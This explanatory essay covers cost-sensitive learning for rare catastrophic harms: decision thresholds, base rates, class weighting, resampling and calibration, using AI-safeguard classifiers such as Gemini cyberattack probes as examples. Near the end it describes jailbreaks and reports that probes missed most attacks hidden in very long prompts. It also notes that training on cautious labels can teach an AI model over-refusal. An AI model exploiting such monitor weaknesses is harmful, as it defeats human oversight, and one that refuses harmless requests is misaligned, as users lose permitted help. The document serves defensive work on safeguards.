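# Asymmetric error costs and classifier training for rare catastrophic events

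## Error costs, base rates and the decision threshold

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. The simplest kind answers a yes-or-no question about each case, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent or whether a message to an AI model asks for help with an attack. Learning algorithms normally train a classifier to be right as often as possible, which treats all mistakes as equally bad.

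In many uses, a classifier's two kinds of error, misses and false alarms, are far from equally bad. Ling and Sheng (2008) give two examples in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*. In a cancer test, a miss can kill the patient by delaying treatment, and in an airport search, missing a bomb is much worse than searching someone needlessly. Cost-sensitive learning is the branch of machine learning that accounts for such differences. When the harm is both rare and catastrophic, its methods lead to classifiers that by design raise far more false alarms than true ones. AI companies now have this problem too. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe classifiers that Google DeepMind runs on its Gemini models to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks, where the dangerous requests look a lot like ordinary security work.

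### Four outcomes and four rates

A flag is a classifier's decision that a case needs action, such as blocking it, sending it to a reviewer or reporting it. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the case needs action and whether the classifier flags it.

| | Harmful case | Harmless case |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | True positive (a catch) | False positive (a false alarm) |
| Not flagged | False negative (a miss) | True negative |

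The base rate is the share of cases that are harmful. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are false. Even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, 99% of a classifier's flags can be false if harmless cases vastly outnumber harmful ones.

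Suppose an AI company's classifier reads a million conversations a day and ten of them are dangerous, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. A classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time but miss all ten. Accuracy is a poor measure here because it counts false positives and false negatives as equally serious, as Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*.

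Most classifiers score each case, and the system flags every case that scores above a threshold. The designer's main decision is where to set that threshold. Lowering it produces more flags, both true and false.

### The threshold that minimises expected cost

Write $p$ for the probability that a given case is harmful, $C_{FP}$ for the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ for the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the case costs $C_{FP}$ if it turns out to be harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Letting the case through costs $C_{FN}$ if it turns out to be harmful, so the expected cost of doing that is $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

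$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}} = \frac{1}{1+r}, \qquad r = \frac{C_{FN}}{C_{FP}}.$$

Here $r$ is the cost ratio, or how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. With a cost ratio of 1, the threshold is 0.5, the usual default. With a cost ratio of 10,000, it is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001, so the system should flag even a conversation that is 99.98% likely to be harmless.

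Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave machine learning its standard statement of this rule. Medicine had an earlier version, which Flores and colleagues trace to Pauker and Kassirer's 1975 cost-benefit analysis of treatment decisions. Elkan's central observation is that it can be best to treat a case as harmful even when it probably isn't. In his credit card example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, loses the whole amount if it approves a fraud, and earns 2% on a legitimate payment it approves. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4%. The costs need not be in money (Elkan also mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness), since only their ratio affects the decision.

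Under this rule, anyone who picks a probability threshold also picks a cost ratio, knowingly or not, because the odds of harm at the threshold equal the ratio of $C_{FP}$ to $C_{FN}$. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) applies this to doctors who prescribe statins to patients above a certain risk of heart disease. A doctor whose threshold is 10% treats a missed cardiovascular event as nine times as bad as a needless prescription.

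The assumption that correct decisions cost nothing is less restrictive than it looks. Ling and Sheng show that subtracting the cost of the correct decision from each column of the cost table never changes which decision is best. What it changes is the meaning of the symbols: $C_{FN}$ becomes the extra cost of a miss *compared with a catch*. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), on detecting the heart-rhythm disorder atrial fibrillation, keeps all four costs in view:

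$$p \ge \frac{C_{FP}-C_{TN}}{(C_{FP}-C_{TN})+(C_{FN}-C_{TP})}$$

where $C_{TP}$ is the cost of a catch and $C_{TN}$ that of correctly leaving a case alone. In that work the best threshold falls from 0.381 to 0.218 as the assumed probability of a stroke rises from 2.5% to 5.5%. For catastrophes, $C_{TP}$ is the term to watch. Suppose that an attack does as much damage as 10,000 false alarms, but that flagging it averts only a tenth of the damage. The cost ratio is then about 1,000 and the threshold about 0.001, ten times higher than the size of the catastrophe alone would suggest. A large disaster justifies a low threshold only to the extent that a flag does something about it.

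All of this assumes that $p$ is a real probability. A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that a fifth of the cases it scores at 0.2 turn out to be harmful. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a small example of what happens without calibration. The cost ratio is 2, so the threshold is one third. One group of cases has a true probability of 0.40, which is above the threshold, but an overconfident model, whose scores lie too close to 0 and 1, scores the group at 0.229 and lets it through. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) also warns that fixed cost thresholds fail to guarantee error rates when the probabilities are poor.

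Scores can support the best decision without being fully calibrated. Flores and colleagues note that they only have to fall on the correct side of the threshold and can otherwise be badly wrong. Ling and Sheng describe empirical thresholding, which does not need accurate probabilities. The designer tries candidate thresholds on labelled data and keeps the one with the lowest total error cost, which works as long as the classifier ranks cases in roughly the right order. With either approach, the designer still has to check the result against known harmful cases, and around a threshold of 0.0001, finding even a handful of those takes tens of thousands of cases.

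### What a low base rate does to the flags

Bayes' rule converts sensitivity and the false positive rate into PPV. With base rate $b$, sensitivity $s$ and false positive rate $f$,

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f}.$$

The numerator is the share of all cases that are harmful and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and flagged. When $b$ is tiny, the second term is much larger than the first unless $f$ is also tiny.

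The threshold for the million daily conversations could be set at A or B. Setting B is more cautious, so it flags everything A flags and more.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 99% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 2% |
| Dangerous conversations flagged per day | 9 | 9.9 |
| Dangerous conversations missed per day | 1 | 0.1 |
| Harmless conversations flagged per day | about 1,000 | about 20,000 |
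| PPV | 0.9% | 0.05% |

Both settings would look excellent on a balanced test set. In use, fewer than one in 100 flags is correct under setting A, and about one in 2,000 under setting B.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through similar numbers for computer security: a million log records a day, twenty of them produced by attacks. Even a detector that catches every attack must have a false positive rate as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If sensitivity drops to 70%, that share falls only to 58%. If instead the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%. A designer who wants believable alarms therefore gains much more from reducing false positives than from catching the last few attacks, but one who mainly fears missing those attacks has the opposite priority.

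PPV depends on the population as well as the classifier. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the same classifier, Setting A would have a PPV of about 31% at the first base rate and about 8% at the second, compared with 0.9% in the running example. Even at these higher base rates, OpenAI accepts some false positives to achieve useful recall. Clinicians who try to predict suicide must also account for the effect of base rates on PPV.

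### When a very low PPV is rational

Each day, setting B catches 0.9 more dangerous conversations than setting A and raises about 19,000 more false alarms, or about 21,000 for each extra catch. B is therefore better only if a miss is more than about 21,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The totals below count all costs in units of one false alarm.

| Cost ratio | Flag nothing | Setting A | Setting B |
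|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 20,010 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 11,000 | 21,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 101,000 | 30,000 |

If a miss is only 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the company does slightly better with no classifier. At 10,000 times it should choose A, and at 100,000 times it should choose B, even though more than 99.9% of B's flags are false. A very low PPV reflects the base rate and the threshold, so it doesn't prove that anyone has made a mistake. Whether the threshold is sensible depends on the cost ratio.

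There is a trap in the other direction. At a cost ratio of 10,000 the rule calls for flagging anything with a probability of harm above 0.0001. The average flag under B has a probability of about 0.0005, five times that, which seems to justify B. Yet the table has A costing about half as much. The reason is that B's average includes all the cases that A flags anyway. The 19,000 or so conversations that only B flags contain 0.9 dangerous ones between them, a probability of about 0.00005 each, which is half the threshold. The fair test of a lower threshold is the extra cases it brings in. (Those extra cases are a mixture too, so some setting between A and B may well beat both.)

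The calculation is only as reliable as the estimate of $C_{FP}$, which depends on what happens after a flag. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a hypothetical example of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and a lie detector more accurate than the research supports. A sensitive setting catches eight spies and implicates 1,598 loyal employees, while a strict one catches two and implicates 39. The sensitive setting therefore produces about 260 extra false alarms for each extra spy caught. The National Research Council found the choice between such settings unacceptable for screening staff at the US Department of Energy. One reason was that imperfect screening tests are acceptable in medicine when a more accurate test can follow, but the polygraph has no such follow-up. Catching one more spy is well worth 260 false alarms if each takes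 two minutes of a reviewer's time, but it may not be if each puts a loyal employee under lasting suspicion.

### Cost ratios inside working systems

Readers can often infer a cost ratio from developers' choices, even when the developers did not start from one. Kramár and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They set the probes' thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of error rates on validation data, with a weight of 50 on the false positive rate for ordinary traffic and 5 on the miss rate.

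At first sight this puts false alarms well ahead of misses. But the weights apply to rates, and the two rates have very different denominators. In the running example, one percentage point of the false positive rate is 10,000 conversations, while one percentage point of the miss rate is a tenth of a conversation. At that base rate, the weights of 50 and 5 imply that a miss is about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. (The true base rate of cyberattack requests may be quite different, and the implied ratio moves in inverse proportion to it.)

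Kramár and colleagues had earlier given misses a weight of 1, which on the same assumption implies a cost ratio of about 2,000. Under the earlier weights, the type of probe they later selected flagged 0.21% of harmless short prompts and missed 16.7% of short attack prompts. Under the final weights, the figures were 0.7% and 8.6%. They changed the weights because they considered the earlier miss rates extremely high. They therefore looked at the error rates before settling the weights, the reverse of the textbook order. This seems reasonable to methodologists and engineers when nobody can name the cost of a successful attack, but the resulting cost ratio reflects a judgement about tolerable error rates more than an estimate of damage.

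A team can also set a limit on false alarms and accept whatever sensitivity results. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents an open classifier for reviewing logged conversations and compares it with others in this way. When allowed to flag at most 5% of safe requests, the classifier catches 78.6% of harmful ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model with nearly the same F1 (a measure that combines sensitivity and PPV), catches only 46.6%. DeepSeek's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so raising the threshold to meet the limit makes it miss many real violations. Two classifiers with similar F1 at their default thresholds can therefore differ greatly in sensitivity at the threshold a team needs.

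A false-positive budget is easier to agree on than a cost ratio, but a percentage can be misleading. In the running example, the 5% limit would allow 50,000 false flags a day with about eight catches, which is more false flags and fewer catches than setting B. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to treat the default threshold of 0.5 as a starting point and choose their own using a labelled sample of their conversations, because false positive rates in use may differ from those on a benchmark.

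### Three places for caution, and the loop behind a flag

The decision threshold is the most visible place to add caution, and the easiest to change later. Developers can also add caution through class weighting, which makes errors on the rare class count more heavily in the training loss, the quantity that a learning algorithm minimises. They can also broaden the definition of a harmful case. If labellers must count borderline requests as dangerous, the classifier learns a wider category, and no later adjustment of the threshold will restore the narrower one exactly.

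Changing only the wording of a classifier's instructions can substantially shift the balance between false alarms and misses. Kramár and colleagues tried nine versions of the instructions with language models acting as classifiers. The versions traded false alarms against misses along a roughly straight line, and none beat the original on both. Developers also disagree about definitions. When Ovalle and colleagues compared public safety benchmarks with their own policy, two AI judges agreed that about 16% of the original labels conflicted with it.

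Adjustments for asymmetric error costs compound when they are made both in training and at the decision threshold. A designer who weights dangerous examples 100 times more heavily in training and then sets the threshold for a cost ratio of 100 may end up with a system that behaves as though the ratio were nearer 10,000. In a safeguard on an AI model, this caution appears as a safety margin, which consists of probably harmless cases that the safeguard is designed to block so that it misses fewer harmful ones.

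Typically, the classifier flags a conversation, a reviewer judges and labels it, and the developer trains the next version of the classifier on the accumulated labels. That version then determines which conversations reviewers see next. A reviewer's criterion, the amount of evidence they require before calling a case harmful, can shift. Reviewers may also develop alarm fatigue, responding more slowly, less often or less carefully after many false alarms. Fatigue breaks the expected-cost rule's assumption that every false alarm costs the same, because a false alarm now can make a miss more likely later. If the developer also trains the AI model itself on these labels, the model may learn over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

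This process produces selective labels, meaning that the true outcome is known only for cases an earlier decision singled out. Under setting A, reviewers see about 1,009 conversations a day. The one dangerous conversation the classifier missed is among the other 998,991, so the next version will train without it, or with it marked as harmless.

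## Class weights and resampling in training

Class weights and resampling build the cost ratio into training, so that the classifier learns to treat misses as worse than false alarms and the decision threshold can stay at 0.5. With a suitable model and plenty of data, this leads to much the same decisions as leaving the classifier alone and moving the threshold. But it distorts the classifier's probabilities, and in a large neural network it may end up having no effect.

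### Three ways to build in a cost ratio

For a yes-or-no classifier, the training loss is usually cross-entropy, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. If $q$ is the model's output for an example and $y$ is the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the example adds

$$-\left[\,y\ln q+(1-y)\ln(1-q)\,\right]$$

to the total. A harmful example adds almost nothing when $q$ is near 1 and a great deal when $q$ is near 0. Class weighting multiplies the harmful examples' contribution by a weight $w$:

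$$-\left[\,w\,y\ln q+(1-y)\ln(1-q)\,\right]$$

With $w=100$, one harmful example counts for as much as 100 harmless ones.

Resampling changes the data instead of the loss. Oversampling repeats harmful examples, and including 100 copies of each gives exactly the same loss as giving each a weight of 100. Undersampling keeps, say, one harmless example in 100, which gives the same balance on average but wastes the rest of the data. SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique), a popular variant of oversampling, creates new harmful examples. It takes a real one, finds its nearest harmful neighbours (usually five), and places a new point somewhere on the line between it and one of them.

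How much to resample is the subject of a theorem by Elkan. Suppose a learning algorithm produces classifiers that use a threshold $p_0$, while the costs call for a threshold $p^*$. The designer should then multiply the number of harmless training examples by

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\cdot\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

With the usual $p_0=0.5$, the second factor is 1. The first factor is the odds at the right threshold, which equal one over the cost ratio. At a cost ratio of 100, the designer keeps one harmless example in 100. This works because removing 99% of the harmless examples multiplies the odds of harm by 100 for every case, so a case with a true probability of harm of 1/101 has a probability of 1/2 in the training data.

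Elkan proved the theorem but advised against relying on it, arguing that changing the balance of examples has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision tree methods produce. He recommended training on the data as given and applying the costs afterwards.

Many practitioners resample without a cost ratio in mind. They make the two classes equal in size because a classifier trained on the raw data seems to ignore the rare one. At a base rate of $b$, this amounts to giving the rare class a weight of $(1-b)/b$. The weight is 99 when 1% of cases are harmful, and 99,999 in the running example of ten dangerous conversations in a million.

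### What a weight does to the probabilities

Take all the cases whose true probability of harm is $p$. Their average weighted loss is $-[\,w\,p\ln q+(1-p)\ln(1-q)\,]$, and setting its derivative to zero shows that the model minimises it by giving the output

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=w\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The weight multiplies the odds. Solving for $p$ gives the correction that recovers the true probability from the model's output:

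$$p=\frac{q}{q+w(1-q)}.$$

With a weight of 1,000, the outputs look like this:

| True probability of harm | Model's output |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 99.1% |

A conversation that is 99% likely to be harmless gets a score of 91%. But the order of the cases stays the same, so measures based only on ranking will not reveal the problem. The most common of these is the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one.

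Flores and colleagues use the same multiplication of odds to adapt a score to a new base rate. They note that developers of medical models often deliberately train on data that are more balanced than the population the model will be used on. The adjustment is valid if harmful cases look the same in both settings and harmless cases do too. It also requires that the model's scores fully reflect the weight used in training, which is doubtful with SMOTE's synthetic examples and with large neural networks.

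### Tests on clinical models

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured the distortion in logistic regression, a simple and widely used classifier. They simulated patients in 24 scenarios, with 2,500 or 5,000 training cases, between 3 and 24 predictors, and base rates of 1%, 10% or 30%. For each scenario they generated 2,000 training sets, which they left unchanged or balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. They then tested the resulting models on 100,000 new cases.

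The main measure was the calibration intercept, the amount one must add to a model's log-odds to make its predictions right on average. It is 0 for a perfect model and negative for one that overestimates risk. If balancing multiplies the odds by $w$, the intercept should be about $-\ln w$, or −4.6, −2.2 and −0.8 at the three base rates. After balancing, the median intercepts were no higher than −4.5, −2.1 and −0.7. Without balancing, they were between −0.05 and 0.03.

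Balancing never raised the median AUC above that of the uncorrected models, and undersampling often lowered it. In the most difficult scenario, undersampling left about 25 patients with the disease and 25 without for fitting a model with 24 predictors, and ordinary logistic regression failed to converge.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,369 real patients with ovarian tumours, 19% of them malignant. At a threshold of 0.5, the uncorrected model detected only 31% of the cancers, the kind of result that leads people to rebalance. Rebalancing raised sensitivity to around 70%, but so did lowering the uncorrected model's threshold to the base rate, with similar false positive rates. Unlike the uncorrected model, the rebalanced models overestimated risk so much that at thresholds of 30% and above, using them to choose whom to treat was worse than treating nobody.

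In *Tipping the Balance*, the largest follow-up, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained published and new models on ten clinical data sets with a total of 605,842 patients. The models included gradient boosting, random forests and neural networks as well as logistic regression. None of the three resampling methods improved the AUC overall, and all three worsened the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes.

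In the data set on undiagnosed diabetes, for instance, 4% of people had the disease. Oversampling left a gradient boosting model's AUC at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.162, while predicting the average risk for everyone would have scored about 0.038. The calibration intercept fell from −0.20 to −3.27, again close to the formula's prediction for a weight of 24. Similarly, in *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction*, SMOTE raised logistic regression's Brier score from 0.076 to 0.130, while a constant prediction would have scored about 0.10.

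In the one exception on ranking, undersampling raised a random forest's AUC for low blood sugar in intensive care from 0.88 to 0.91. Andersen and colleagues suggest that, with 3.7 million cases, removing cases from the common class may have improved the trees. But the precision-recall AUC, which gives more weight to the rare class, fell from 0.22 to 0.19, so it's doubtful that the model got better at finding the rare cases.

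It is less clear how fully recalibration corrects the miscalibration caused by rebalancing. In the logistic regression simulations, re-estimating the model's intercept on the original data brought the calibration intercept back to almost zero. However, Andersen and colleagues cite 2025 simulations of several machine learning methods by Carriero and colleagues, in which standard recalibration did not fully remove the error. A likely reason is that a new intercept shifts all the log-odds by the same amount, so it can't fix predictions that are also too extreme, as they often were after oversampling and SMOTE. Rebalancing and then recalibrating also has little point if rebalancing did not improve the ranking.

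These experiments used base rates of 1% or higher, well above those of rare catastrophic events. The distortion should grow as events get rarer, since it follows from the algebra. Balancing the running example would shift the log-odds by about 11.5. It is less clear whether resampling would help ranking at such low base rates, and Andersen and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to highly imbalanced data. They also tested only full balancing, and milder ratios such as 1:4 might do less harm.

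### When weighting gives a better classifier

The strongest argument for weighting applies to models that are too simple to represent the true probabilities. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved that if a model can represent them, ordinary training followed by a change of threshold gives the best possible decisions once there is enough data, so the designer doesn't need to retrain when the costs change. If the model can't, its best version depends on the cost ratio, and changing the threshold may not produce it.

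Their illustration has two classes of points on a plane, one spread out horizontally and the other vertically. The ideal boundary between them is a curve, but the designer uses a classifier that can only draw a straight line. The line must misclassify some points, and the costs determine where those errors do the least damage. As the cost ratio moves from one extreme to the other, the best line rotates 90 degrees. Moving the threshold shifts the line without changing its angle, whereas retraining with a weight can rotate it.

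Limited models of this kind are common in practice. A linear probe on a language model's activations, for example, also separates the classes with a flat boundary. A more flexible model would reduce the problem, but Dmochowski and colleagues point out that it may overfit, because the effective size of the data set is closer to the number of costly examples than to the total. Weighting suffers from the same scarcity because it makes the model depend heavily on those few examples.

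In their experiments, the gains from weighting varied by data set. On two medical data sets with a few hundred cases each, cost-sensitive training was not much better than moving the threshold. On two data sets with tens of thousands of cases, a method that minimises an approximation of the actual cost noticeably outperformed moving the threshold, and the simpler weighted loss generally came close to it. They also tested 1,000 loan applications to a German bank, where the cost of a mistake varied by applicant. Moving the threshold earned an average of 3.0 Deutsche Marks per applicant and weighting earned 19.8. Both averages are very noisy, with standard errors of 18.1 and 14.7, although a paired test favoured weighting.

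Resampling also has practical benefits. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a data set with 100 harmful cases has ten million harmless ones, most of them easy to classify. Neural networks learn from small batches of examples, and only about one in 390 random batches of 256 would contain a harmful example. Discarding most of the easy harmless cases greatly reduces the computation needed for training. This need not harm calibration much if the designer then applies the correction formula to the scores or recalibrates on ordinary traffic.

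A class weight also builds a single cost ratio into the classifier. An AI company may want to use the same score to block some conversations and send others to a reviewer, and a wrongful block does more harm than an unnecessary review. With a calibrated score, the company can set a separate threshold for each action.

### Why weights fade in large neural networks

The argument about limited models assumes that the classifier must make some mistakes on its training data, but large neural networks often make none. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested what weights do in that situation. (Importance weighting means any weighting of training examples, including class weighting.) They trained image classifiers for 1,000 passes through the data to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour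 of dogs.

Early in training, the weights had a large effect on how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. The effect then shrank, and by the end most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Networks with the same weight but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The 82% figure is somewhat inflated because each model's label was a majority vote over nine runs. The effect faded even when Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabelled 5% of the training images, because the networks memorised the wrong labels.

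*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) presents a theory of how example weights affect the boundary a model learns. When a model can separate the training classes perfectly, training moves it towards the boundary with the widest margin, the largest possible distance to the nearest examples on either side. The positions of the examples determine that boundary, and their weights affect only how fast the model approaches it. When some examples from different classes overlap, the weights continue to shift the boundary in the part of the data that the model cannot separate.

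*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple explanation of why the effect of class weights fades. Giving an example a weight of 100 is the same as including it 100 times, and 100 copies of a point constrain the boundary no more than one does. The effect of plain oversampling should therefore fade as well. Undersampling removes points, so it can move the boundary, and Byrd and Lipton found that it had a lasting effect on their networks' predictions.

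Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the loss. Let $z$ measure how far an example lies on the correct side of the boundary. For well-classified examples, cross-entropy is close to $e^{-z}$, and

$$w\,e^{-z}=e^{-(z-\ln w)}.$$

A weight of 1,000 therefore corresponds to an extra margin of about 6.9. As training continues, the network's outputs grow without limit, so this fixed amount matters less and less. Wang and colleagues proposed a loss that falls off like $1/z^{\alpha}$ instead. With this loss, a weight rescales $z$ by a constant factor, so its effect persists as $z$ grows. In their experiments, this loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. But in their analysis, the weight that works well is about the cube of the imbalance between the classes, so a designer could no longer read the weight as a cost ratio.

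In 2019, Cao and colleagues proposed changing the margins directly, with a loss that requires a wider margin for rarer classes. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, showed that this method can miss the best classifier even with unlimited data. They suggested subtracting the logarithm of each class's frequency from its logit (the raw score that a network converts into a probability) after training, or building the same offset into the loss.

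They judged the methods by balanced error, the average of the error rates on each class. On an image data set in which the most common of ten classes was 100 times as frequent as the rarest, balanced error was 27.2% with ordinary training and 26.7% with the wider margins. Adjusting the logits after training reduced it to 22.6%, and adjusting them in the loss reduced it to 22.3%. With only two classes, adjusting the logits after training is the same as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to the base rate. One of the more successful remedies for the fading effect of class weights is therefore a way of moving the threshold, and its effect can't fade because it is applied after training. According to Wang and colleagues, the effect of adjusting the logits in the loss can fade unless the designer stops training early or uses regularisation, which penalises large parameters.

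*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) accepts that weights do not change the result of long training, but notes that they can speed up its early stages and help when combined with the newer losses. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weighting when a designer retrains only a network's last layer. The model then has too few trainable parameters to fit every example, so the choice of weights matters again.

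A weight of 100 has an uncertain effect when someone fine-tunes a language model as a safeguard. Byrd and Lipton found that the language model BERT, which people typically fine-tune for three or four passes over the data, needed more than 100 passes before its predictions settled under the most extreme weights. So the weight probably has some effect in normal use, but how much depends on when training stops. L2 regularisation also preserved some of the effect, while dropout, another standard technique, did not. Byrd and Lipton objected that the strength of a cost ratio should not depend on settings that designers choose for unrelated reasons.

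This makes the correction formula risky for such models. If a weight of 1,000 had no effect on a network's scores, the formula will turn an accurate score of 0.5 into 0.001. Estimating the correction from labelled cases held out from training is safer.

### Counting the same cost twice

When a weight does take full effect, the danger is applying the cost ratio again at the threshold. That is how a weight of 100 and a threshold of 1/101, each right on its own for a cost ratio of 100, together act like a ratio of 10,000. A score of 1/101 means odds of 1 to 100. The weight has already multiplied the odds by 100, so the true odds at this threshold are 1 to 10,000. In general, the two numbers multiply:

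$$\text{effective cost ratio}=w\times r.$$

At a cost ratio of 1,000, setting A in the running example costs 2,000 a day in units of one false alarm, the more cautious setting B costs 20,100, and having no classifier costs 10,000. A designer who mistakenly counts an extra factor of 100 will choose as though the ratio were 100,000, which favours B, even though B costs about ten times as much as A and twice as much as having no classifier.

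The extra factor is easiest to overlook when it comes from balancing the classes, because balancing does not look like setting a cost. Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, warn that correcting imbalance for its own sake can conflict with minimising total cost. Using a threshold of 0.5 with a fully balanced classifier implies a cost ratio equal to the number of harmless cases per harmful one. In the running example that ratio is about 100,000, regardless of what a miss costs. Lowering the threshold to 1/101 would raise it to about ten million.

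Menon and colleagues likewise warn that a designer who builds their logit adjustment into the loss should not apply it again after training, because the model's outputs already include it. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports a test of two overlapping corrections on images from 100 classes. Adding balanced sampling to logit adjustment raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 31.4%, but lowered it on the most common classes from 62.4% to 48.7% and overall from 47.2% to 45.0%.

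It is possible to use both a weight and a threshold without double counting. If the weight has taken full effect, the right threshold for the model's output is

$$q>\frac{w}{w+r}.$$

With no weighting ($w=1$), the threshold is the ordinary one. When the weight equals the cost ratio, the threshold is 0.5. A designer who wants a cost ratio of 100 but trains with a weight of only 10, perhaps to avoid overfitting, should flag scores above 1/11.

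Teams that adopt a classifier from someone else may not know what class weight $w$ was used in training, or whether the labellers had already erred on the side of caution. They can estimate $w$ from the calibration intercept on a sample of ordinary traffic, which should be close to $-\ln w$ if the model was otherwise well calibrated. A precise estimate requires a fair number of confirmed harmful cases.

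## Setting a threshold when the harm has hardly ever been seen

The threshold formula uses two numbers, the probability that a case is harmful and the cost ratio. A bank can check both against its fraud records. An AI company guarding against a catastrophic attack may never have seen one, so it tests its classifier on a few real or invented attack requests and guesses how much damage a miss would do.

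### What a perfect test record proves

Suppose a classifier catches all 30 of the dangerous conversations that a company has on file. If its true miss rate is $m$, the chance of a perfect record on $n$ independent cases is $(1-m)^n$. That chance falls to 5% when

$$m = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if an event never occurs in $n$ trials, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most about $3/n$. For 30 conversations the limit is 10% (9.5% without the approximation), so the classifier may still be missing nearly one attack in ten. A single miss among the 30 would raise the limit to about 15%.

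Drug companies apply the rule of three to side effects that never appeared in their trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators' guidance calls for using the rule even when a side effect is first discovered after the drug is on sale, which can make a very rare side effect look fairly common. A trial of 300 people can't bring the upper limit on the risk below 1%, however safe the drug is.

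The limit is a worst case, and putting a worst case into a cost calculation can mislead. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, describe a baby, Smith's daughter, who tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects about 1 in 250,000 newborns. None of the 13,000 babies tested before her had been positive. If that record meant a false positive rate of zero, she certainly had the disorder. At the rule of three's limit of 3 in 13,000, the PPV was only 1.7%. Smith and his co-authors instead started from a rough expectation, informed by the test's developers, that 1 in 1,000 healthy babies would test positive. The 13,000 clear results brought this down to 1 in 14,000, which gave a PPV of 5.3%. (The baby was healthy.)

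Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, point out that the supposedly conservative limit on false positives was not cautious, because it made the disease look less likely. For a decision like this one, they recommend the average of all the plausible rates, weighted by how probable each one is. With so few data, the average depends heavily on the starting assumptions. For the classifier that caught 30 out of 30, two standard "uninformative" starting points give expected miss rates of 3.1% and 1.6%. With ten dangerous conversations a day and a cost ratio of 10,000, the expected daily harm from misses then equals that of about 3,100 or 1,600 false alarms, compared with 9,500 at the rule of three's limit. Experience with similar cases narrows the range a great deal when it exists, as it does for a new drug that closely resembles an old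 one, but it may not exist for a new kind of attack.

The rule also assumes that the known cases are independent and come from the same population as future attacks. Test sets for AI safeguards rarely meet either condition. Kramár and colleagues tested their Gemini probes on 17,108 jailbreaks (prompts reworded to slip past safeguards), but they created these jailbreaks by applying a list of known tricks to a much smaller set of attack requests. Of the 2,147 very long attack prompts they built, 1,711 contained requests also in the training data, leaving 436 for a clean test. One common type of probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of attacks placed in very long prompts, a weakness that testing on more short attacks would not have revealed.

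### Checking a probability of 0.0001

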